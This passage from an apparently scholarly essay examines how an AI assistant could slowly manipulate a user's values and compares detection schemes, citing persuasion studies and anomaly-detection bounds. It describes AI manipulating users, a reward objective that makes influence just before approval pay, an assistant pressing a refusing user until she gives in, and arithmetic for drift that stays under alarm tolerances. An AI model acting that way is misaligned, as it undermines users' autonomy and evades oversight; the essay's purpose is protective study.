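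The test can also rule out changes that a person would welcome from every point of view. One reader of the sequence compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. For example, someone might sensibly commit in advance to addiction treatment that she cannot interrupt. Deciding at the start gives her some control over the process, but she gives up the ability to reverse it, and the account leaves open how to weigh the two.

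An endorsed state is especially likely to prevent legitimate change once somebody has written it down. Ammann, adapting an argument by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, points out that explicit measures of value narrow people's attention. Schools that rely on grades tend to overlook curiosity and wisdom, which makes it harder to notice that the grades omit them. If Mara's review at 35 produced a list headed by "family" and "effective giving", an assistant that chose her reading by that list would show her little else, and she would probably judge her life by the same headings at the next review. Reviews should therefore include open questions about what has come to matter to her, asked before she sees the old list.

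### Co-reasoning, step by step

A formal review every few years is of little use for disputes that arise between reviews. Lang proposes that adviser and user settle these as they come up, by *co-reasoning*. The adviser keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and it gives advice meant to bring her closer to the person she wants to be. Co-reasoning begins when she disowns a value that the adviser has attributed to her in these models.

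1. The adviser considers the same three explanations as with the lapsed vegetarian: its models are wrong, she has changed, or she is denying a value she still holds.
2. It asks about the past. If she says she never held the value, the models are probably wrong, and if she says she no longer holds it, she has probably changed. But somebody who is insincere or mistaken about herself could say either.
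3. It asks what she thought and felt when she heard the advice. A sense of having betrayed herself suggests weakness of will, while feeling like a stranger to the old value suggests real change. Neither is conclusive.
4. Each side gives reasons. An adviser that doubts her account must explain why, and the explanation must match how it actually reached the doubt. She must explain why it should believe that her values have changed, though she need not show that the new ones are better.
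5. The adviser revises its models or, if the conversation has settled nothing, leaves them alone until it learns more.

Lang applies this to a man who follows utilitarianism, roughly the view that one should do whatever produces the most good overall. When the adviser suggests that he give away his spare wealth, he says the theory is too demanding. This may be a good objection or an excuse. The adviser could ask whether other commitments have seemed too demanding, whether he kept them anyway, and what is different now. They might conclude that he now believes in helping people only when it requires little sacrifice, or that he was never really a utilitarian.

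The adviser may ask the user for a lot of explanation if a change is abrupt, significant and poorly motivated, and very little if it is minor and clearly motivated. Lang stresses that the adviser only declines to revise its models without adequate reasons, and does not veto or coerce. That distinction is reasonable if the adviser only gives advice. But if Mara's assistant also manages her bank account and acts on its model of her, its refusal to revise the model could amount to a veto.

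The sliding burden of proof gives little protection against gradual change. Suppose again that Mara moves her savings to the cause in forty steps of 2.5%. Each step is minor, and she has a clear motive for it, perhaps an article the assistant showed her that morning. The adviser accepts the step and updates its model of her, so the next step also differs from that model by only 2.5%. She can give away everything without ever having to meet the heavier burden. If an honest friend had persuaded her in a single evening with one good argument, she would have had to explain herself at length, so the rule hinders that friend more than it hinders a patient manipulator.

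Lang recognises that values can shift so gradually that nobody notices until some event draws attention to it, and expects the adviser to compare a user's behaviour over long periods. One remedy is to set the burden by the total change since the user's last review, so that Mara, at 40, would have to account for twenty changes at once. This is a clear improvement, though a manipulator could still spread the change over several reviews. Mara may also have an explanation ready for each one, because the assistant has been giving her reasons for years.

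### Which self sets the standards

Mara's values include her views about how to reflect well, and these can change too. Suppose that at 30 she believes nobody should settle an important question without a week alone. At 35 she spends a week alone and concludes that she thinks better in conversation, so she decides to settle important questions by talking them through with a well-informed adviser instead. At 40 she talks through her savings with the assistant and approves the gift to the cause. Whether that approval is valid depends on whether the assistant applies the standard she held at 30 or the one she adopted at 35.

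| Who sets the standards for reflection | Is her approval at 40 valid? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mara at 30 | No | Holds her to an early view of how to think |
| Mara at 40 | Yes | Whoever changes her standards can then get her to approve anything |
| Each earlier self, for the next change of standards | Yes | The standards can still move a long way in small steps |
| The developer | Depends on the developer | The developer may profit from the answer |

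Lang discusses this problem in a footnote. If users can personalise the adviser's theory of how values change, along with everything else, a user can later ask to replace that theory. The adviser would then have to use the old theory to judge whether her change of mind was genuine. If it decided that the change was genuine, it would have to abandon the theory it had used to decide. Lang calls such cases self-defeating, and thinks they arise whenever users can personalise how an adviser accepts or challenges revisions. In Lang's view, developers can stay neutral on most moral questions, but not on how values change.

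The paradox may be less serious than it looks. A country can use its rules for amending the constitution to amend those rules, and the new version then applies to later amendments. An adviser could do the same with a user's standards for reflection, as the third row of the table describes. But this doesn't provide an independent check. If the assistant had influenced Mara's week alone at 35, say through the reading list she took with her, that influence would compromise everything she later approved by the new standards.

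Lang's solution, in which developers fix the standards, provides a check that Mara's changing opinions can't undo, but her assistant's developer favours the cause. It would help if someone else wrote the standards, published them before any dispute, and applied them to everybody. It would also help if the standards required little more than true information, enough time, and the absence of anyone with a stake in the answer. Even these requirements are not neutral, because a woman brought up to take hard questions to a priest or her parents may see a week alone as a way of avoiding good advice.

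The regress has to stop at some standard that no further standard has approved. People already trust some ways of thinking more than others without a complete justification, and a designer can do no better. Someone still has to decide who chooses the stopping point and when. Mara at 30, before the assistant had influenced her, is a good candidate to choose the first set of standards. Letting her choose at that age how she will later reflect also does less harm than letting her choose where the money goes, because the later Mara can still reach any conclusion after her week alone.

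### Defending answers that nobody gave

All these proposals assume that people who examine their values can tell which ones they hold. Experiments on *choice blindness* give reason to doubt this. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people to rate their agreement with a page of moral statements. They then used sleight of hand to replace two of the statements with their opposites, without changing the ratings, and asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

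*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), a later study, is more directly relevant to co-reasoning. Strandberg and colleagues reversed some of the participants' answers about political issues, and participants corrected only about half of the reversals. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to give arguments for them. A week later, both groups' attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, considerably more so among those who had given arguments.

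Lang's method relies on the user giving reasons. If the adviser has an accurate picture of Mara, asking for her reasons will help her think. If it falsely tells her, by mistake or by design, that she has always cared more about strangers than about family, asking her to explain why may help make that true. Lang also worries that users will trust the adviser's description of them over their own, and that a false description will become self-fulfilling. A simple precaution is to ask Mara what she thinks before showing her any record of what she used to think. Another is to keep the original record where the adviser can't edit it.

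These experiments are weaker evidence against long reflection than against quick confirmation. Participants had only minutes and no reason to suspect a trick, and the reversals concerned single answers on a survey. Mara would probably notice if someone told her she had never liked her sister. But an alarm that only prompts her to confirm that she means it gives her about as much time as the participants had.

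Even without trickery, a review may change the values it is supposed to record. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. *Constructive Alignment* cites research suggesting that this happens mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. These effects don't justify giving up reviews, since reflection is partly for making up one's mind, but they give considerable influence to whoever words the questions, especially on subjects about which Mara has no settled view.

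### Consent that comes afterwards

Philosophers call a person's later approval of an earlier intervention *subsequent consent*, and some think it can justify the intervention. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin (not the author of *Life's Dominion*) describes parents' restrictions on their children as a wager that the children will later see that the restrictions were wise. A boy made to go to the dentist will probably be glad of it at 20, and most people think this counts in his parents' favour.

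The standard objection is that an intervention can produce the consent that is supposed to justify it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines two people in full possession of their reason who hold different religious beliefs, and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's faith against their wishes. Both would later accept their new beliefs sincerely. Rawls says we still may not convert them. Since the two would have swapped religions, their later approval also seems to be poor evidence that either change was an improvement.

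Excluding all consent that the intervention caused would exclude too much. The lessons that teach a girl to read also lead her to value books and to approve of having been taught. To distinguish her from Rawls's converts, we need to look at how she changed and whether the process informed her judgement or bypassed it, because we cannot learn this from her approval afterwards.

### An AI scored on final approval

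Carroll and colleagues show what could happen if developers trained an AI to win this kind of approval. Under their *final reward* objective, the person's reward function at the end, R_θH, scores every step. This is appealing because people tend to understand their lives better in retrospect. But the person's earlier objections don't count, so Carroll and colleagues call the result "carte blanche" for influence.

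Bob is the simplest example. When whichever Bob was present scored each step, converting him gave a higher total only from the third step. Under final reward, it does so after one step, because he ends up influenced and gives that step 100 points if the AI shows him a video, but ends up natural and gives it 10 if the AI leaves him alone.

The objective also affects when the AI should influence the person. In the earlier example, influence makes her a more generous judge, raising her score for being left alone from 5 to 25 and her score for being influenced from 0 to 20. Over ten steps, the AI does best under final reward by leaving her alone for nine and influencing her on the last, just before she gives her verdict. This earns 245 points, compared with 50 for never influencing her. Similarly, rewarding an assistant whenever its user approved of her life at a yearly review would give it an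 incentive to influence her in the week before.

This applies to an assistant that gets credit for the next approval. If Mara's assistant pursued what she approved at 35 and gained nothing from her next review, it would have no reason to win her over. But until that review, it would have the same faults as an assistant that pursues a fixed snapshot.

Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to a common way of training chatbots, in which people compare a model's replies after reading them. A model can do well by flattering the raters, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. Evidence is mixed on how strong this pressure is in practice. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement, and selected the replies that scored highest with a preference model, a system trained to predict which replies people prefer. This did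 not make replies that took over the user's judgement much more or less common.

*Constructive Alignment* makes final approval a constraint on the AI instead of its goal. It measures how dissatisfied a person is at the end of a period with everything that happened in it. Dissatisfaction is high if she would then prefer some readily available alternative, and the AI may follow only policies that keep it below a set tolerance. Because the AI gains nothing by reducing dissatisfaction further, it has a weaker incentive to manufacture approval. But the measure still relies on her judgment at the end of the period, so Alice, once soothed into contentment with fast food, would report no dissatisfaction.

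The paper combines this constraint with others, including limits on total influence, and mentions the possibility of requiring approval over a window of time. That would be better for Alice if the window opened before the soothing had worked, since she would still have been horrified. But it leaves open why her later opinion should prevail over that earlier horror, which final approval was supposed to settle.

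### What Claude's users regretted

The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues offers some evidence on which changes people approve of afterwards. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or actions, and for signs that this had actually happened. About 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 0.018% showed signs of actions inconsistent with the user's values.

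Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them, even after ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. People in the other group had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and they often regretted it immediately. Some said that it "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

Ratings followed the same pattern. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated exchanges, those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief got a thumbs-up more often than average, while those with signs that the user had acted or made value judgements against their own values got one much less often. This is roughly what one would expect if people judge the past by their present outlook. A woman who sends a cruel message still has the values by which she condemns it, whereas someone who has come to believe in a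 conspiracy judges the conversation while holding that belief.

The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers identified actions against a user's values partly by her expressions of regret, so low ratings for those exchanges are unsurprising. Users also rated whole conversations, usually without the week of reflection that Mara's reviews would require. If someone came to regret a belief a year later, that regret would not appear in the data. Distorted value judgements are the kind of change that matters most for Mara. The researchers found no signs of them in the main sample, but their method could hardly have detected a change that the user did not recognise herself.

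### Reliance that a person would endorse

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Claude should behave, treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just provide it. It is different if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

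This standard is hypothetical. Claude estimates what the person would say if she reflected, so nobody has to hold a review. That suits small matters such as code, which few people would want to spend a week thinking about. It is riskier for a long relationship, because Claude makes the estimate even though its own influence is in question. If asked at 30 whether she wanted an assistant to guide her giving for ten years, Mara might have said no, but at 40 she would probably say it had been a great help. Both answers could be sincere and carefully considered.

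Anthropic doesn't leave everything to the user's approval. Under its constitution, Claude should also draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life, and flattery, manipulation, encouraging isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns are listed as corrosive. Those standards would count against the way Alice's assistant soothed her, however content she became. Claude should also respect the user's right to make decisions about her own life, so it has to weigh that right against these standards.

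For decisions as large as Mara's, an assistant could replace part of the estimate with her own answer. It could ask her at 30 what kinds of reliance she would accept and how she would like to review them, then give her answer to someone else for safekeeping. If she disagreed with that answer at 40, the assistant would still have to decide what to do, but she would at least be disagreeing with something she had said.

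## How each choice stands up to slow manipulation

Slow manipulation is harder to catch than sudden manipulation because it can work through a long series of changes that each stay within the tolerance. If Mara had asked to give all her savings to the cause a week after her 30th birthday, a fixed snapshot, a rolling window and a last endorsed state would each have given the assistant reason to question the request. Two thought experiments show how someone can willingly accept every step in a series of small changes and reach an outcome she would have refused at the start.

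### The self-torturer and the pacifist

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man who wears an electrical device with settings numbered from 0 to 1,000. In the account given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), each setting adds so little current that he can't feel the difference from the one below. Once a week he can try all the settings and then decide whether to move up one from his current setting. Each move earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He prefers the higher of any two neighbouring settings because it feels the same and pays more. At setting 1,000 he would have ten million dollars and be in excruciating pain, and he would rather be at 0 with nothing. If he acts on his preference every week, he will reach 1,000 in about nineteen years.

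This man gets into trouble because he compares each setting only with the one before, though nobody manipulates him and his preferences never change. Suppose he can feel a difference only when two settings are at least fifty apart. This week's setting never feels worse than last week's, or than the average of the last twenty weeks, which is only about ten settings lower. From the fiftieth week, it does feel worse than setting 0. By then he can stop but not go back, just as Mara could stop giving to the cause but not recover what she had already given.

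Philosophers agree that the self-torturer should stop somewhere but disagree about why. Michael Bratman thinks a rational person sticks to a sensible plan and considers how he will see things at the end of it, and the self-torturer can foresee that he will regret going on. Tenenbaum and Raffman treat avoiding extreme pain as a vague project, like writing a book, which no single moment completes or ruins. On their view, he doesn't need to fix a stopping point in advance, as long as he stops in good time. If they are right, an assistant watching over him could tell that the total had become too large but couldn't single out any week as the mistake.

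In the second case the person himself changes. The writer Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him a murderer. He refuses, but he might well accept the same amount for a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. He might plan to stop after five pills, but the man deciding about the sixth has only 95% of Gandhi's original reluctance and doesn't much mind falling to 90%. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with a version five points more willing to kill, he will keep taking pills until he is a murderer.

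Bratman's advice to think about future regret protects the murderous Gandhi much less than the self-torturer, because Gandhi won't regret where he ends up. Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit to a limit before taking the first pill. For example, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who must destroy them if he takes more than five pills. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but the original Gandhi has to set it, because the Gandhi at 95% would like to set one at 90%.

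An AI that checked Gandhi against a fixed snapshot, with a tolerance of five points, would object to the sixth pill. An AI that used his last endorsed state instead would not object if he had reviewed and approved his values after the fifth pill. Mara is more like Gandhi than like the self-torturer, but she is worse off in that Gandhi knows what each pill does, while nobody tells her which conversations are changing her or by how much.

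### How fast a moving average can drift

Computer security has a similar problem. Some intrusion detection programs use an average of recent network traffic as their reference point and flag anything further from it than a set tolerance. Because the average keeps updating, someone who supplies part of the traffic may gradually shift what the program treats as normal. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far the reference point can shift. They measure the shift, D, in tolerances, so D = 3 means that the reference point has moved three times the distance that would have triggered an alarm at the start.

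Suppose the window holds n observations and someone steers i new ones. The largest possible shift is then

D = i/n.

An observation that passes the check is at most one tolerance from the average and makes up 1/n of it, so it can move the average by at most 1/n of a tolerance. These shifts add up. If the assistant makes one observation a day and its window is a year long, the reference point can move by one tolerance a year for as long as the steering continues.

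A system with lifelong memory starts with n observations and never discards any. Each new one then counts for less than the one before, and the shift grows much more slowly:

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The table gives the minimum days of steering needed for each shift, assuming both systems start with a year of daily observations (n = 365).

| Shift in the reference point | One-year window | Lifelong memory |
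|---|---|---|
| 1 tolerance | 365 days | about 630 days |
| 2 tolerances | 730 days | about 2,330 days |
| 3 tolerances | 1,095 days | about 6,970 days |
| 5 tolerances | 1,825 days | about 53,800 days |

A shift of three tolerances takes three years with the window. With lifelong memory it takes about nineteen years, and a shift of five would take longer than anyone lives. But lifelong memory slows legitimate changes just as much, as it did for the woman who became religious at 60. Kloft and Laskov make the same point about networks, where a system that never discards anything can't keep up with legitimate changes in traffic.

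These figures slightly understate the problem. Mara's present wishes can be one tolerance ahead of the reference point without prompting a question, so when the reference point has moved by three tolerances, her wishes may have moved by four. The formula for the window also assumes that old evidence fades gradually. Kloft and Laskov say it is essentially equivalent to drop the oldest observation each time a new one arrives, but the evidence in such a window is on average only half as old, so the reference point can move up to twice as fast. This is why an evenly weighted one-year window with a tolerance of one change let Mara make two changes a year.

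### When only some of the evidence is steered

A manipulator rarely controls everything an assistant learns about a person. Suppose a share ν of the observations is steered and the rest still reflect the person's original values. Kloft and Laskov show that the expected shift then levels off at

D = ν/(1 − ν).

The steered share can push the average outwards by up to one tolerance, with a force of ν. The rest pulls it back towards the original values with a force of (1 − ν) × D, where D is how far the average has moved from them. The shift stops growing when the two forces are equal. With a one-year window and daily observations, the expected shift, measured in tolerances, is as follows.

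| Share of observations steered | After one year | After ten years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| One half | 0.39 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Nine tenths | 0.86 | 5.7 | 9 |

This appears to strongly favor rolling windows. An assistant's maker who influenced a tenth of what Mara did and said would never move her reference point by more than about a ninth of a tolerance on average. To move it by three tolerances, the maker would have to control at least three quarters of the evidence.

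However, the formula assumes that the other observations still centre on the original values. This is reasonable for a network, where honest users don't change their behaviour because an intruder has sent something odd. It is a poor assumption about Mara, because all the evidence about her values comes from her. If a tenth of her conversations change her mind, they will also affect what she tells her sister and which charity appeals she answers.

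If the unsteered evidence moves half as far as the reference point does, a small extension of the formula gives a long-run shift of 0.22 instead of 0.11 when a tenth of the evidence is steered. If the unsteered evidence moves just as far, nothing pulls the reference point back and the shift has no limit. It grows by a tenth of a tolerance a year, which is slow but would still reach a full tolerance by the time Mara is 40. The protection therefore depends on whether some of the evidence comes from parts of her life that the influence hasn't reached. Ilan, who has used AI since he was four, may have very few such parts.

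Kloft and Laskov also consider a system that stops updating and returns to an earlier state it treats as safe when it wrongly rejects too many ordinary observations. If the limit is 1%, someone who steers a tenth of the observations can shift the average by at most 0.12 tolerances. An assistant could use a similar rule. If what Mara says over dinner with her sister begins to look out of character, the reference point may have drifted, and the assistant should stop updating it until someone has checked it.

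### Snapshots that stay still and endorsements that follow one another

With a fixed snapshot, D is always zero. A manipulator can move Mara by one tolerance before the assistant questions her, and the assistant questions her again at every further step in the same direction. It would also question her about any growth that large.

An assistant may change how it reads the snapshot even though the snapshot itself stays the same. Suppose Mara recorded at 30 that she wanted her savings to help "the people I am responsible for", by which she meant her sister's children. As the assistant applies this to new situations, it might count a goddaughter when Mara is 33, a neighbour's family when she is 36, and anyone the cause could help when she is 40. Each reading is close to the one before, so the assistant has in effect applied a rolling window to the meaning of a fixed document. To prevent this,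 Mara could give several examples at 30, including people she doesn't mean, and the assistant could test every new reading against those examples instead of against the previous reading.

The last endorsed state changes only when Mara approves a new one. If the assistant questions only changes since her last review that exceed a set tolerance, a manipulator can shift her values by up to that tolerance between reviews without prompting a question. Once she approves her current values, the assistant measures later changes from there, and the manipulator can shift them by the same amount again. Gandhi becomes a murderer in the same way, through a series of versions of himself that each accept the next. More frequent reviews give a manipulator more chances to repeat the shift.

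The next table compares five arrangements over Mara's ten years, with a tolerance of five changes. The second column shows how far a perfectly skilled manipulator could move her from her values at 30 without the assistant questioning her, if he controlled all the evidence and she approved her current values at every review. The third column shows when the assistant would first question Mara if she made four changes a year, as in the original example. Both averaging systems start with a year of evidence from before she turned 30, and the one-year window gradually gives old evidence less weight.

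| Reference point | Furthest unquestioned move by 40 | First question about Mara's forty changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot | 5 changes | At 31¼ |
| One-year window | 55 changes | Never |
| Lifelong memory | About 17 changes | Just before 32 |
| Last endorsed state, reviewed every year | 50 changes | Never |
| Last endorsed state, reviewed every five years | 10 changes | At 31¼ |

The arrangements that restrict the manipulator would all lead the AI to start questioning Mara within two years, even if friends and books had changed her mind instead. The other two would leave her alone but offer almost no protection. Questioning her early seems acceptable if the snapshot serves only as an alarm, but if it served as a veto, it would obstruct her from the age of 31.

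The table slightly understates the case for yearly reviews, because each review also gives Mara a chance to notice the manipulation. Suppose a quick yearly review has a 10% chance of exposing it, and a week of reflection every five years has a 50% chance. Over ten years, the chance of exposure is about 65% with the quick reviews and 75% with the long ones. These figures are invented, but the results are close enough that frequency alone doesn't show which schedule is better. The calculation also assumes that the reviews are independent, which favors the quick ones. If Mara missed the pattern nine times because she trusts her assistant, she will probably miss it the tenth time too.

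A possible remedy is to limit how many endorsements can build on one another. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. In Stuart Armstrong's post *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to Death*, a man who wants to be more altruistic passes through a series of revised selves and ends up concerned for objects as well as living things. In a discussion of the post, one commenter proposes allowing only two or three steps between a person's present values and the values the AI acts on. Mara's assistant could similarly accept two or three endorsements and then compare her with her 30-year-old self again.

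The same commenter worries about a stricter rule, under which the AI would never give someone values that he objects to now. That rule would prevent a committed racist from ever becoming less racist. Another commenter imagines children who learn that they will one day care more about work than play, and who set out to solve the "problem of growing up". A limit of two or three steps allows more change than the stricter rule, but a person who changes a great deal for good reasons will still reach the limit eventually. The limit would do the least harm if reaching it led only to a conversation about how she got there.

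### Noise and the smallest usable tolerance

Every arrangement lets through at least one tolerance's worth of manipulation. The tolerance can't be made small to limit this, because the assistant would then treat ordinary inconsistencies in Mara's answers as changes of mind.

Suppose the assistant asks Mara about her savings every week and her answers vary around a settled view with a standard deviation of one point. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the reference point is accurate, a tolerance of two points will produce two or three false alarms a year. A tolerance of three points would produce about one in seven years, but it would also give a manipulator 50% more room. In a window that moves by three tolerances, the shift would increase from six points to nine.

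The assistant can reduce noise by averaging several recent answers before making the comparison. Averaging four weekly answers halves the standard deviation, so a tolerance of one and a half points would work as well as three did without averaging. This makes the assistant about a month slower to respond to a sudden change, which is a small loss if the manipulation takes years. Averaging won't remove the effect of a mood that lasts for months.

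### Where values differ from network traffic

The formulas express everything in tolerances, which makes sense only if there is an agreed way to measure the distance between two sets of values. A network engineer can test a distance measure on real intrusions, but no such test exists for values. The tables count Mara's forty changes equally, so a new opinion about birthday presents counts as much as a new opinion about what she owes her family. Whoever decides how much each change counts also partly decides which changes the assistant detects.

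Intrusion detection also begins with examples that everyone agrees are bad, whereas the cause Mara comes to favour may be excellent. D is calculated the same way whether a company misled her or her sister's illness taught her something, so a large shift shows only that she has changed a lot.

The direction of the changes may offer a clue that distance alone doesn't. If Mara changed in forty equal steps in unrelated directions, many would partly cancel out, and she would typically end up only about six steps from where she began. Forty steps in the same direction would take her forty steps away. An assistant that tracked both the number of changes and the total distance could therefore notice when something had been pushing her steadily one way, but it couldn't tell whether the cause was manipulation or something benign, such as a good teacher.

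Finally, the formulas describe the worst case, in which every steered observation has the greatest effect the check allows. Mara will ignore or forget some of what her assistant tells her and argue with the rest. The figures for D show what a reference point fails to rule out. Experiments are needed to measure how much influence real assistants have.

### What remains of one conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate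 effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in conversations on policy questions. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group they faced. In a longer follow-up in September 2026, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation, and most of the effect had faded.

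| Persuader | Effect just after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

Each effect is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to a non-political conversation. The remaining effect of the human persuaders was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect was distinguishable from zero, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The researchers registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up.

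Another of their experiments resembles Mara's situation because it involved a charity. Participants talked with an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked with a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. If this carries over to larger sums, one evening of persuasion by the assistant is unlikely to determine where Mara's savings go next year. It could still matter a great deal if she signed the papers that evening, which is a good reason for a waiting period.

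Opinions about policy may be easier to change, and quicker to change back, than values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured moral judgements and found that the effects were still present 14 to 16 days later. However, only 47 people completed the follow-up, and their average age was 22.6. Two weeks is also too short to show whether the effects would have faded over several months, as the political ones did.

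What people say may also be a poor guide to what they will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. This is a problem for all three reference points because they mostly record what a person says she values. Mara might keep telling her assistant that family comes first while her standing orders to the cause increase. An assistant looking for slow manipulation should therefore compare her actions over time as well as her statements.

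### Whether many conversations add up

For Mara, whether the effects of many conversations add up matters more than how much of one conversation's effect lasts. Suppose the assistant discusses the cause with her once a month, and each conversation moves her by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If 40% of each shift survives the first month, 40% of that survives the second, and so on, she will never be more than about 17 points from where she began, because at that point each conversation only replaces what has faded since the last one.

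But the longer follow-up suggests that influence doesn't fade at a constant rate. The researchers found that about 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If only 40% had carried over from each month to the next, about 0.01% would have been left after ten. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but part of the effect seems to fade quickly and part slowly. If 1.4 points of each monthly shift lasted indefinitely and added up, Mara would reach the end of the scale in about six years.

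Opinions probably become harder to move as they approach the end of the scale, and she may tire of the subject. The true figure could be anywhere between these two extremes. The experiments can't narrow the range because they didn't test whether repeated conversations on the same subject sustain or compound the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

*Talk2AI* (2026), a step in that direction, is a dataset of more than 30,000 turns of conversation in which each participant discussed one topic with one AI model over four weeks. The topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics and health misinformation. The dataset also includes participants' personality profiles and measures of persuasion after each session. It should help show whether a fourth conversation still persuades people as much as the first, but four weeks is about 1% of Mara's ten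 years.

Other longitudinal studies of similar length mostly measure outcomes other than changes in values. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled studies lasting three to twelve weeks that measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy with a chatbot, psychological dependence and how people saw their relationships. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding established questionnaires about values to detect such changes. They also point out that participants in these studies talk to the AI on a schedule, sometimes drop out, and know that researchers are recording them. Knowing this may make them more guarded than Mara is with an assistant she has used since she was 30.

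Theory gives some reason to think that influence can accumulate even in careful people. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) discusses a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which an idealised user has no emotions or vague goals and updates her beliefs rationally on whatever she hears, yet can still gradually come to believe something false. A simulation can't show how often this happens to real people, but it suggests that being sensible is not enough protection if one source supplies most of the information.

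### Whether people notice

People would have much less need for a reference point if they usually noticed slow manipulation. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants were very bad at noticing one warning sign, inaccurate claims. How strongly they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the proportion of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also associated as strongly as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. These were single conversations with strangers. Mara would have years to catch her assistant in an error, but she might also stop checking over that time.

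Yao argues that drift is hard to detect because the assistant may become more pleasant to use as drift occurs. As the assistant learns a person's habits, it seems more useful and understanding, but it may also rely more on its picture of her and less on what she is saying now. In Yao's example, a tired user repeatedly refuses to write a report for work, and the assistant takes each refusal as a sign that it needs a better way to persuade her. She eventually gives in, feels somewhat proud when the report is done, and trusts the assistant more. Yao offers this as an illustration, not data, but it fits the high ratings that Claude's users gave to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs.

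*Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* describes a similar process in which a person asks narrower questions over time and grows more confident without learning anything new. It proposes that people decide in advance which signals to watch for. For example, someone who notices that she keeps rephrasing the same question could stop and ask for the strongest argument on the other side. This takes little effort and doesn't need a record of an earlier self. But Mara has to remember to look for the signal, and she is least likely to do so when the conversation is going well.

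Telling people about manipulation while it happens can greatly reduce its effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask advice from an AI that secretly pursued a harmful aim. Some of them used an interface that labelled manipulative tactics, explained how they worked and revealed the hidden aim. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards that aim than those of people without the interface. In interviews during development, one user described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how" and said that the labels made it clearer.

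The interviews also suggest that people can recognise crude manipulation. Many of those who tried an early version saw through the AI without help, so Smith and colleagues made it subtler for the main experiment. That experiment covered only one conversation, so it provides little evidence about whether people would still read the warnings after a hundred conversations. The researchers also knew the AI's aim because they had set it. Mara's assistant would need an outside auditor with access to its instructions, and perhaps to its maker's finances.

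These warnings also depend on recognisable tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and appeals to authority. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive instruction was to provide facts and evidence. If Mara's assistant showed her forty accurate articles in favour of the cause and none about the alternatives, software that looked for manipulative language might find nothing to flag. A comparison with her values at 30 would at least show that they had changed a lot, and a list of what she had read would show that it all favoured the cause.

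## People who grew up with AI and have no uninfluenced baseline

Mara's values at 30 at least show how far she has moved since. Ilan, who is 22, has no such baseline, because he has used the same assistant since he was four. It read him bedtime stories, helped with his homework and, in his teens, kept him company most evenings. He now wants to live alone because he finds other people tiring, and to spend an inheritance from his grandmother on a lifetime subscription to the assistant, which would profit its maker. Ilan may be naturally solitary, as many people were long before AI, or eighteen years with a companion that never interrupted him or seemed bored may have made other people seem tiring by comparison.

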